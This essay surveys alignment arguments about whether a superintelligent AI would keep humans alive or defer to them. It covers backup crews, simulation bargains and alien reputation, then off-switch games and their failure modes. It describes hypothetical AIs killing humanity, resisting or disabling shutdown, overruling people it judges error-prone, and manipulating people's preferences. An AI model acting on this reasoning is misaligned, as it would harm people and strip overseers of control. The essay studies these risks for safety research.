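Nate Soares takes the risk of a rival seriously, arguing in *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing people would be easier than monitoring clever opponents forever. One commenter replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources on guarding against humans and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from them. If we use those upper limits as the actual values, V is still about 10⁻⁷ without the better machines, but about −1.4 × 10⁻⁹ with them. If guarding works that well, the decision depends mainly on whether the agent can build a better backup.

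In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humans are useful for many things but rarely the best solution to any of them. For example, teams of a human and a chess program now play worse than the program alone. Similarly, they think an agent that wants a repair crew unlike its usual machines could design one, perhaps using living cells instead of chips.

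The agent might not be able to avoid every flaw, though, because a mistake in its own reasoning could affect both the original machines and the replacements. Humans are the only crew it didn't design, but they would lose some of this independence if the agent taught them everything they knew for thousands of generations. They might also forget how to do the repairs. So much of this knowledge is unwritten that a crew would need regular practice to have close to a 10% chance of success.

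The essayist A. Nobody also ends up doubting the proposal, conceding that an advanced AI wouldn't truly need humans, would probably use them only alongside its own systems, and might find even a negligible risk of rebellion intolerable.

### Whether people are too complex to replace

An agent that wanted to learn might keep people because it couldn't predict them. Tom Dekan argues this in *AI Needs Us?* using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but the shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is usually about as long as the list of results. Dekan thinks a human life may be more like the coin tosses, with no full description much shorter than the life itself.

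He adds that some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning the only way to find out what they will do is to let them run. Tiny errors can also grow very fast. To predict the ninth collision on a billiard table, you need to include the gravitational pull of a person standing beside it, and by the 56th you need every particle in the universe. If human society is like this, even a superintelligence would have to watch real people to find out what they do.

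One commenter replied that, by the same reasoning, the AI would build ever larger computers to calculate the digits of pi, since that is the only way to learn them. Dekan answered that a superintelligence would prefer to study more complex things, and that people are more complex than pi. But by the measure he started from, random noise is about as complex as data can be, so an agent that wanted only complexity could record radioactive decay and ignore people.

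Being unpredictable doesn't make people worth keeping either. An agent has to predict what people will do only if they exist. If it wants to know how human societies work in general, it can learn from a simulation even if the simulation diverges from the future of this particular society. Dekan objects that a detailed simulation might contain conscious beings, in which case switching it off would be like killing them. An agent that cared about this would already have a better reason to spare people than their unpredictability.

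### The only known example of its kind

A more promising argument is that an agent that expects to travel for billions of years has a good reason to study humans carefully, because they are the only species we know of that evolved naturally and built advanced technology. In *Message to Any Future AI*, an open letter to future AI, Turchin (2021) suggests that an AI could simulate human history to estimate what kinds of alien AI it might meet. Chakrabarti (2025) makes a similar point in another open letter, *Epistle to the Successor*.

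But it might be able to do so from records. Turchin thinks a few milligrams of advanced computing material could store exabytes of data (an exabyte is 10¹⁸ bytes). A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections, so if each took ten bytes to describe, a map of one brain would take 10¹⁵ bytes. At an exabyte per milligram, brain maps for everyone alive would weigh about eight kilograms. This rough estimate assumes that a map of the connections is enough to reconstruct how a person thinks, which nobody has shown.

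One of Dekan's commenters thinks an AI would need some real people to check its simulations against, but only until the simulations were good enough. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that an AI interested in its own history might preserve human brains or keep a digital file of how our atoms were arranged, neither of which would require anyone to stay alive.

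Living people would still have an advantage if the agent wanted something new. Chakrabarti suggests that a few of the billions of humans produce startlingly original ideas, while the rest sustain the civilisation that makes those ideas possible. Human thinking might also complement the agent's own. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence that wanted a variety of opinions could design minds far more diverse than humans that used much less energy.

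However, the agent could study both humanity and designed societies. If it had already studied a billion designed societies, giving each as much energy as the Earth receives, one more might teach it less than humanity would. This depends on how quickly it runs out of interesting designs, which we have no way of estimating.

### Why an interest in humans need not be good for them

An agent that finds humans especially valuable for one of its purposes may still be able to make humans who serve that purpose better. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page on Yudkowsky and Soares's site, gives the example of an AI that loves symmetry. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if only humans satisfied its taste, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the clones using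 as few resources as possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare keeping humans for their usefulness to chicken farming. Chickens are in no danger of dying out because people don't yet have a more efficient way to make eggs. But farmers have bred them to lay faster and often keep them in terrible conditions. Chickens raised for meat can grow breasts so large that they can't walk. The pressure to treat them better comes from people who care about chickens, not from people who want more eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same argument to AIs that value truth, beauty or curiosity, including to the hope at Elon Musk's company xAI that an AI devoted to truth will want to keep us.

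Their argument is convincing for any purpose that something else could in principle serve, but less convincing for an agent that values the original, as a collector does. A commenter on Dekan's essay makes a similar exception for purposes that refer to humanity or the past. A better-designed species wouldn't satisfy an agent that wanted to know what happened to humans. But general curiosity wouldn't be enough to give an agent that goal, because it would have to care about humanity in particular.

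### Keeping the option open

An agent might not yet know what it could use humans for. If it keeps them alive, it can still change its mind later, but killing everyone is hard to undo. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström and colleagues, 2023), the open letter that Chakrabarti revised, therefore urges a future AI to preserve humanity in case it later discovers a reason to want us. The letter adds that bringing humans back might take more resources than keeping them, and that revived humans would be less likely to trust the AI.

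A commenter, answering in the role of an AI that wants only to make squiggles, said it would probably keep humans for a while because doing so takes few resources. But its top priority would be working out the best strategy, and once it had finished, uncertainty would no longer give it a reason to keep them. That period could be a tiny part of a long-lived agent's future. Even a million years of study would be only a millionth of a trillion-year future.

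Turchin also asks an AI that must kill humanity to freeze or scan everyone's brains first, as late and as painlessly as possible, to keep the option of reviving them. He argues that revival will be easier later, when resources are more plentiful. That may be better than permanent extinction, but if an agent's scanners are good enough, the value of keeping this option gives it little reason to leave anyone alive.

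### What other AI systems would think

Sparing humans might also affect how others treat the agent. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive argues that people who depend on secure property have reason to avoid even easy theft, because everyone fears being robbed next. An AI that seized humanity's land might likewise lose the trust of other AI systems. Chakrabarti adds that one of those systems might be secretly loyal to humans.

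In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI systems could make agreements with each other and leave humans out. Countries similarly trust each other's promises without first checking how each treats its livestock. One AI might also dominate the rest, or several might merge or build a joint successor, leaving no other AI to reassure. If other systems did remain, they would know that they can defend themselves and humans can't.

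Chakrabarti has a better argument, which applies to an agent that plans to spread between the stars. Such an agent can't closely supervise copies many light years away, and their goals may change. If it establishes a norm that agents do not destroy their creators, its copies may be less likely to turn on it. But the agent could try to build that rule into them directly. Sparing humans would help only if the copies learned from the agent's example or used that example to judge whether the agent was sincere about the rule.

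### What aliens would think

Aliens are a more important audience for an agent with a trillion years ahead of it, since they may be the most likely threat to its rule. Miller and colleagues suggest that treating humans well would show aliens that the agent can be trusted, and that humans could serve as its ambassadors. Aliens who had picked up old broadcasts from Earth might know whether the humans they met were survivors or recent replacements.

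Sparing humans would be weak evidence of good character, though, because it takes so few resources that even an indifferent agent might do it. Suppose aliens think an agent is equally likely to be decent or indifferent. They expect a decent agent always to spare its creators and an indifferent one to do so half the time. If they find the humans alive, they raise the chance that the agent is decent from 50% to 67%. If they find that the agent killed them, they lower it to zero. The agent could therefore damage its reputation more by killing humans than it would improve it by sparing them.

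*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes making this worry last longer by sending messages to sunlike stars in the Andromeda galaxy. A misaligned AI could not conclude that nobody was there until a reply had had time to arrive. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away, so a message and its reply would take about five million years. That is a long time for humanity but only 1/200,000 of a trillion years, and if nobody replied, the AI would lose much of its reason to wait.

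The aliens would also have to care about humans in particular. One reader of the Redwood Research notes on AI takeover estimated a chance of about 5 to 10% that dealings with aliens would lead an AI to keep humans. This reader thought many aliens would have to be sad about losing humanity in a way that a trillion other happy beings couldn't make up for. Yudkowsky and Soares think the most plausible way for humanity to live on after an AI takeover is for the AI to sell its records of us to aliens, who would run digital copies for their own purposes, but they don't consider this a happy ending.

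### What the owners of a simulation would think

The agent might also worry that its world is a simulation. If advanced civilisations often simulate the period when the first powerful AI appears, most AI systems that seem to be in that period are simulated. Some of those simulations could be tests of how an AI treats the people who made it.

Turchin puts the chance that an AI is in a simulation at 50%, the chance that the simulation is testing the AI's behaviour at 10%, and the chance that the main thing under test is how it treats its creators at another 10%. Multiplying these gives

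0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005

or half a percent. He thinks treating humans well would take less than a millionth of the AI's resources, so if failing the test meant losing everything, behaving well would be worth at least 5,000 times its cost. He calls these probabilities minimum estimates but gives little reason for the last two. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the simulation's owners want something else, such as to see how fast an AI can grow.

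Donald Hobson objected to an early version, arguing that an AI should ignore the test if it cares only about the real world. Nothing it does in a simulation would affect the real world, so it should act as though its surroundings are real.

David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) avoids this objection by promising a reward in the real world. He proposes that any human civilisation that builds a safe superintelligence should run many simulations of civilisations that fail to do so. If a simulated AI takes over but changes its code so that it will leave the humans free on Earth for at least a billion years, the real civilisation gives it ten real planets.

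Suppose p is the chance that the AI is in one of these simulations. Sparing the Earth loses it one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if it is in the simulation, so it should spare the Earth if

10p > 1 − p

which is true if p is more than 1/11, or about 9%. Matolcsi accepts that the AI may lose more from delay than from giving up a planet. He estimates that a year's delay would put at most one part in 100 million of the reachable universe out of its reach. If humanity had a 10% chance of succeeding, a successful civilisation would need to offer about one part in ten million of its resources to make up for this.

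### Why the offer might fail

A commenter pointed out that the AI, if it won, could also run simulations and reward simulated copies of itself for ignoring humans. Matolcsi replied that the AI would have to outbid humanity, and that some people would give up far more than one planet to save the Earth. The commenter also argued that the number of simulations shouldn't matter to a sensible agent. On this view, humans can bargain only with what they would own in the worlds where they succeed, so a civilisation with almost no chance of success has almost nothing to offer.

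Soares, replying to Matolcsi, fears that humanity is in that position. A 50% forecast may mean only that we don't know whether the problem is too hard for us. If it is, people like us may succeed in very few versions of history. If success would have taken 75 lucky coin tosses, its chance was 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 3 in 10²³. The survivors would then struggle to buy back even one star for everyone else, even if they gave up everything they had. Matolcsi thinks the odds are much better, and that civilisations broadly similar to ours could make the offer too.

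Tiny probabilities can also count against keeping humans. A commenter on *Alignment by default* noted that a small chance of being in a simulation might matter less to an AI than a small chance that people would build a rival. Both chances may be large early on, when the AI has little power and the simulation would be easy to run. Later, humans are less of a threat, but the AI also has more evidence that its world is real, because nobody is likely to simulate a whole galaxy just to test it.

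Matolcsi therefore wants the AI to commit to protecting humans before it learns much more, so that the protection could outlast the AI's doubt about whether it is in a simulation. But a billion-year promise would cover only a thousandth of a trillion-year future, and Matolcsi admits that an AI might refuse to take the simulation argument seriously. Turchin estimates that his own message has about a 1% chance of making an unsafe AI safer.

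### How many people each reason would keep

Turchin's estimates show how much difference it makes whether the agent keeps records, a few people or everyone. The last column gives the reasons that would justify each choice.

| What the agent keeps | Mass needed | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Stored records | a few milligrams | history, the option of reviving people, sale to aliens |
| A small group in a space station | a few thousand tonnes | backup, checking simulations |
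| All of humanity in space stations | 100 billion tonnes | studying a large society, rewards for saving lives |
| The Earth and everyone on it | 6 × 10²¹ tonnes | approval from others who want people left free |

The backup argument favours the small group. In the example above, people added 10⁻¹⁰ to the agent's future even when it had better machines. A few thousand people in a sealed shelter would use hardly any energy, so they would be worth keeping if their chance of building a rival was below one in ten billion. Billions of free people would find it much easier to build one in secret. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a reply that reuses the title of Miller and colleagues' letter, makes the same point more generally. It accepts that some of the letter's arguments are valid reasons to keep some humans, but far fewer than are alive now.

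The writer A. Nobody expects the caretakers to live comfortably, because content people are less likely to rebel. The AI would limit births and raise each generation to know no other life. But people who had lost the ability to question anything might be useless in an emergency, and restrictions on having children have often caused unrest. An agent that wanted capable caretakers would therefore have to allow them some independence, though not a say in its plans.

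A curious agent could have reason to keep a large, free population if it wanted to know what free people do. Captives would be poor evidence of this, just as zoo animals are poor evidence of how their species lives in the wild. Measuring something simpler, such as how common a trait is, would take far fewer people. A random sample of 10,000 is enough to estimate that to within about one percentage point.

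Only reputation gives an otherwise indifferent agent a direct reason to respect people's freedom, because somebody else sets the standard for good conduct. Matolcsi would give an AI ten planets for leaving humanity alone, minus a share for anyone it killed, but only two for a small free population or for digital copies. He would add up to ten for improvements to the Earth that its inhabitants didn't really disapprove of. Other audiences might demand much less. Aliens who collected intelligent species, for example, might be satisfied with a zoo. One commenter on Miller and colleagues' letter feared that such appeals could persuade an AI to keep people alive in conditions worse than extinction.

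## An agent that consults humans because it is unsure of its goal

The reasons considered so far would lead an agent to keep people alive, or at most to leave them free, but not to give them any control over what it does. One argument for giving them control applies to an agent that wants what humans want but isn't sure what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that such an agent can gain by letting a person switch it off.

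### How the game works

A robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a human. U may be positive or negative, and only the human knows it. The robot has three options:

- act at once, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it (U) or switch the robot off (0).

Acting at once stands for any way of bypassing the human, such as disabling the off switch. The robot's only aim is to do as well as possible for the human.

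A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting always gets the better of the two results. Let G be the chance that the action is good multiplied by how good it would then be on average, and let L be the same for harm. Acting is worth G − L, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth G. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best option, is therefore

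Δ = min(G, L)

The gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Then G is 6 and L is 4, so acting is worth 2, waiting is worth 6, and the gain is 4.

Waiting helps the robot only if the human's decision depends on U. If lightning were as likely to switch the robot off before a good action as before a bad one, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. The result also assumes that the human makes no mistakes, that asking takes no time or resources, that the game has only one round, and that the robot has no other way to learn about U.

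### How the gain shrinks

The agent gains less from asking as it becomes more confident. The table keeps the payoffs at +10 and −10.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of asking | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 9.998 | 9.999 | 0.001 |

Once the agent is 99% sure, it will stop asking questions that carry a penalty of more than 0.1. Some of this drop in questions is welcome. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022), Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks, before picking up a mug or rinsing a plate, whether it should shut off. The robot would be safe but practically useless, and they would prefer one that asks only when it is really uncertain.

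An agent that lives for a trillion years has plenty of time to become sure of what people want, so its reason to ask any particular question will shrink. But the gain from asking is also proportional to the stakes, and a long-lived agent makes some very large decisions. Suppose it is considering taking the Sun apart, and would lose 1 part in 70 million of its hydrogen by waiting a thousand years for people to answer. If the delay reduces the project's value by the same fraction, and doing the project against people's wishes would be as bad as doing it with their support would be good, the agent should ask as long as it sees more than a 1 in 70 million chance that people don't want the project.

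### Agents whose goals don't refer to human wishes

The argument doesn't apply to an agent that only wants to calculate the digits of pi. It already knows its goal, and being switched off would mean fewer digits. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent which treats its goal as settled sees human intervention as interference rather than correction. It might still ask an expert a factual question, but it has no reason to let the expert stop it.

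Uncertainty about its goal isn't enough to make an agent consult humans. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of an AI told to make staples if snow is purple and paperclips otherwise. This AI is unsure what to make until it looks at some snow, and it never needs to ask anyone. For an agent to need to ask, its goal has to refer to human wishes, and humans have to be the best source of information about them.

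Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows how to give an AI even the goal about snow. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, replies that this problem applies at most to systems based on deep learning, the method behind today's leading models. He adds that future systems might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program.

### When people make mistakes

Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whichever answer is right, and that the agent is at least 50% sure the action is good. If p is the chance that it is good, the gain in the example becomes

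Δ = 10 × (1 − p − ε)

The agent should defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. Higher stakes don't change this, because they increase the benefit of the human's corrections and the harm from the human's mistakes by the same factor. An agent that is 99% sure will overrule anyone who is wrong more than 1% of the time, even when deciding what to do with the Sun. For the largest decisions, the agent is therefore more likely to stop consulting humans because they make mistakes than because asking them takes time and resources.

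*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives a more everyday example, in which an AI assistant is 90% sure that its owner, Alice, would like an expensive hotel. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, the assistant does better by booking without asking. Neth points out that people lie to others, and sometimes to themselves, about what they want.

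The assistant could also listen to Alice and then ignore her. At an error rate of 2%, obeying her is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because the assistant will book the hotel whatever she says.

Real people tend to make more mistakes when little is at stake. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, use a standard model of this, in which the human approves an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). A larger β means a less rational human. If the agent's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², it defers only if

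|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

With β = 1, the human wrongly rejects an action worth 2 about 12% of the time. An agent that expects the action to be worth 2 will defer to her if the variance of its belief about that worth is at least 4. If it then learns enough to cut the variance to 1, it will defer only on actions it expects to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors accept that an agent shouldn't always defer to people. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can do better for them than one that follows their orders literally. But an agent much more capable than people might decide that none of them are competent enough to defer to.

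### When the agent knows what people know

People and machines usually know different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with an AI that helps someone delete files. The human knows which operating system she has, and the AI knows which kind of code it has been given. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoffs for running the code are:

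| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is to let the code run only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4, even though the AI sometimes runs code that the human would have stopped if she had known everything.

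Garber and colleagues also prove that the AI never needs to ask if it knows everything relevant that the human knows, and that it can always let her decide if she knows everything it knows. If either can tell the other everything, the listener can make the decision. People could therefore continue to make decisions if a long-lived agent could explain to them everything relevant, but this would become harder as the agent's knowledge grew.

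Giving the human some of the information she lacks can make the AI consult her less often. In a variant of the example, the human at first knows only the first digit of her system's version number. Telling her the full number raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but under the best policy the AI then asks her less often.

### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's main objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers because it lacks information will stop deferring once it has the information. If it foresees this, it may also resist being switched off now.

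Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI that thinks people might want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer tries to switch it off. The AI rules out blue paperclips, but if it guesses between the other two, it has only a 50% chance of being right. If people left to themselves would achieve more than half of what the AI is aiming for, letting them switch it off is better than guessing. But the AI would do better still to refuse to be switched off, find out what people want, and provide it. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors had noted the same weakness. If the robot has other ways to learn about the goal, it may have reason to disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

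A long life makes this option more attractive. Freedman and Gleave extend the game to 100 rounds, with one action worth −1 and another worth +1. The robot proposes the first action, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot should conclude that this action is bad, but it still has 99 rounds to try the other one, so it stays on. With a trillion rounds left, even a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a harmless action worth 1 a round would be worth 1,000 in expectation.

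Freedman and Gleave suggest letting the human answer "wait" as well. A human who says "shut off" when she could have said "wait" is telling the robot that it has nothing useful left to do. This works if the robot trusts her judgement about the rest of its operating life, but they also argue that people make more mistakes when they evaluate long and complicated plans.

### When more learning does not help

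If the agent has learned exactly what people want, they may not mind that it has stopped asking. The danger is that it has learned something else. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can remove the reason to obey. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.)

In one of Carey's games, a safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value it has. But one machine in ten has a sign error and values the bad outcome at +54. That machine prefers the risky action in both cases, so it takes that action whatever the human says. The bad outcome therefore happens at least 5% of the time, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human is better off not using the machine. An ordinary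 off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine ignores it.

If the machine has to obey a shutdown order, the human can tell it to take the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which gives an average result of 0.9. This fails if the machine can bypass the point at which the shutdown button takes effect. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly, in a system that has no incentive to remove it.

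More evidence doesn't correct an error like this, because the agent interprets all its evidence through the faulty goal. Gleave gives the example of an AI convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. If you ask for chocolate, it may decide that you are biased against admitting your real tastes. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a similar risk for agents that modify themselves. An agent might delete a concept such as consent because it doesn't seem to improve its results, and people's later complaints about consent would look like noise to it. An agent short of memory would have an extra reason to delete such concepts.

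Russell replied to Yudkowsky that a well-designed AI would start with a very wide range of possible goals and narrow it gradually. While doing so, it would act cautiously and ask permission, and it would never become certain of something false. If its final goal gave people 99.9% of what they wanted, that would probably still be much better than they could manage alone.

Yudkowsky answered that the agent will stop investigating before it is certain, when more information is worth less than the resources needed to get it. He expects that any learning rule people can now state would then leave the agent with a goal very far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an agent that nobody needed to stop, but even that agent wouldn't let anyone change it. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two sides mainly disagree about whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that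 nobody can correct. If that couldn't happen, the agent might serve people well without giving them much say.

### If human preferences keep changing

An agent can't finish learning what people want if they keep changing their minds. In the earlier example, suppose the agent is 99% sure that people want the action, but each year there is a 1% chance that their preference reverses. After ten years without asking, it is only 90% sure, and the gain from asking has risen from 0.1 to 1. So it should ask again from time to time, as long as there are people whose minds can change.

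The agent will stay unsure of its goal, and so keep consulting humans, only if human values really change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes real change from people gradually discovering what they wanted all along. In the second case, the agent could eventually work out what they want.

But an agent that serves changing preferences can also try to change them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine an AI that can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. At first, Bob would rate being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but once he believes them, he rates each further one at +100. An AI that maximizes the sum of his ratings, using the preferences he has at each step, will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

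A more general result has been proved for simple cases in which an agent can permanently change people's preferences. If the change raises their average long-run satisfaction by any fixed amount, an agent that plans far enough ahead will make the change. Suppose it loses 1,000 units of satisfaction now and adds 0.001 a year afterwards. An agent that doesn't discount the future breaks even after a million years, which is a short time if it expects to last a trillion.

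Telling the agent to follow people's original preferences doesn't solve the problem. If someone starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the agent will try to keep them one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and find that each either risks harmful influence or makes the agent too cautious to be useful.

### If some doubt always remains

An agent may never learn what people want just by watching them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses what happens when two possible goals call for the same human action. Suppose Alice has one of two goals, which the agent thinks are equally likely. Only action A serves the first goal, while A and B serve the second equally well, so with the second goal she would pick between them at random. If the agent sees her take A, then by Bayes' rule its belief that she has the first goal rises from 1/2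 to only 2/3. If A were the single best action for both goals, its belief wouldn't change at all.

Doubt about its goal gives the agent a reason to ask humans only if their answers could reduce that doubt. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors explain that an agent that can't learn any more about its goal behaves exactly as if it were certain that its goal was the average of the possibilities. If asking does reduce the doubt, the agent will need to ask less in future.

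New situations would give the agent a better reason to keep asking. Nobody has had to decide whether to put out a star, so the agent could learn little from past behaviour about what people would want. It could face many such questions over a trillion years. To keep asking, it would still have to think people's answers were better than its own predictions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when humans make errors, uncertainty is necessary for deference but doesn't guarantee it.

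### Valuing human control for its own sake

An agent could also let people decide because it values their control, rather than because it expects to learn from them. An accurate understanding of human wishes might lead it to do so, since many people want to run their own lives and would object if an agent decided everything for them, however well it chose.

If the agent places only a fixed value on human control, high enough stakes can outweigh it. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that an action is good and thinks that people are wrong 5% of the time. In the earlier example, it would lose 0.4 on average by deferring to them. An agent that values their control at 1 will still defer, but it will overrule them if the stakes are a thousand times higher, because it would then lose 400 on average by deferring.

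*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points to another possibility, a non-Archimedean utility, under which no amount of one good can make up for losing any of another. An agent that ranked human control above everything else in this way wouldn't give it up even for a galaxy's resources. But it might give up almost everything else to avoid a tiny chance of disobeying, which would make it useless for most purposes.

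Another approach is to make the agent indifferent to being switched off, by giving it the same reward for shutting down as it expected for carrying on. Carey found this fragile. The agent leaves its shutdown button alone if it would lose slightly more than it gained by interfering, but if it could gain even slightly by reusing the button's parts, it will do so. An agent with billions of years to look for small gains would probably find one. *The shutdown problem* (2024), in *Philosophical Studies*, proves three theorems which suggest that the difficulty is general. Agents that meet harmless-looking conditions will often try to stop people from pressing the button, or to get it pressed, and may accept a loss to do so.

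Agrawal and colleagues list newer ideas, including agents whose goals have a strict order of priority and agents that have preferences only between futures of the same length. The second kind wouldn't choose a longer life over a shorter one just because it was longer.

A design that works for one agent can still fail for a group. In one model, two agents that would each wait for approval alone will also wait together if the effects of their actions simply add up, but they may not if the effects combine in other ways. This matters for an agent that has spread copies around many stars, because people would need all of those copies to keep deferring to them.
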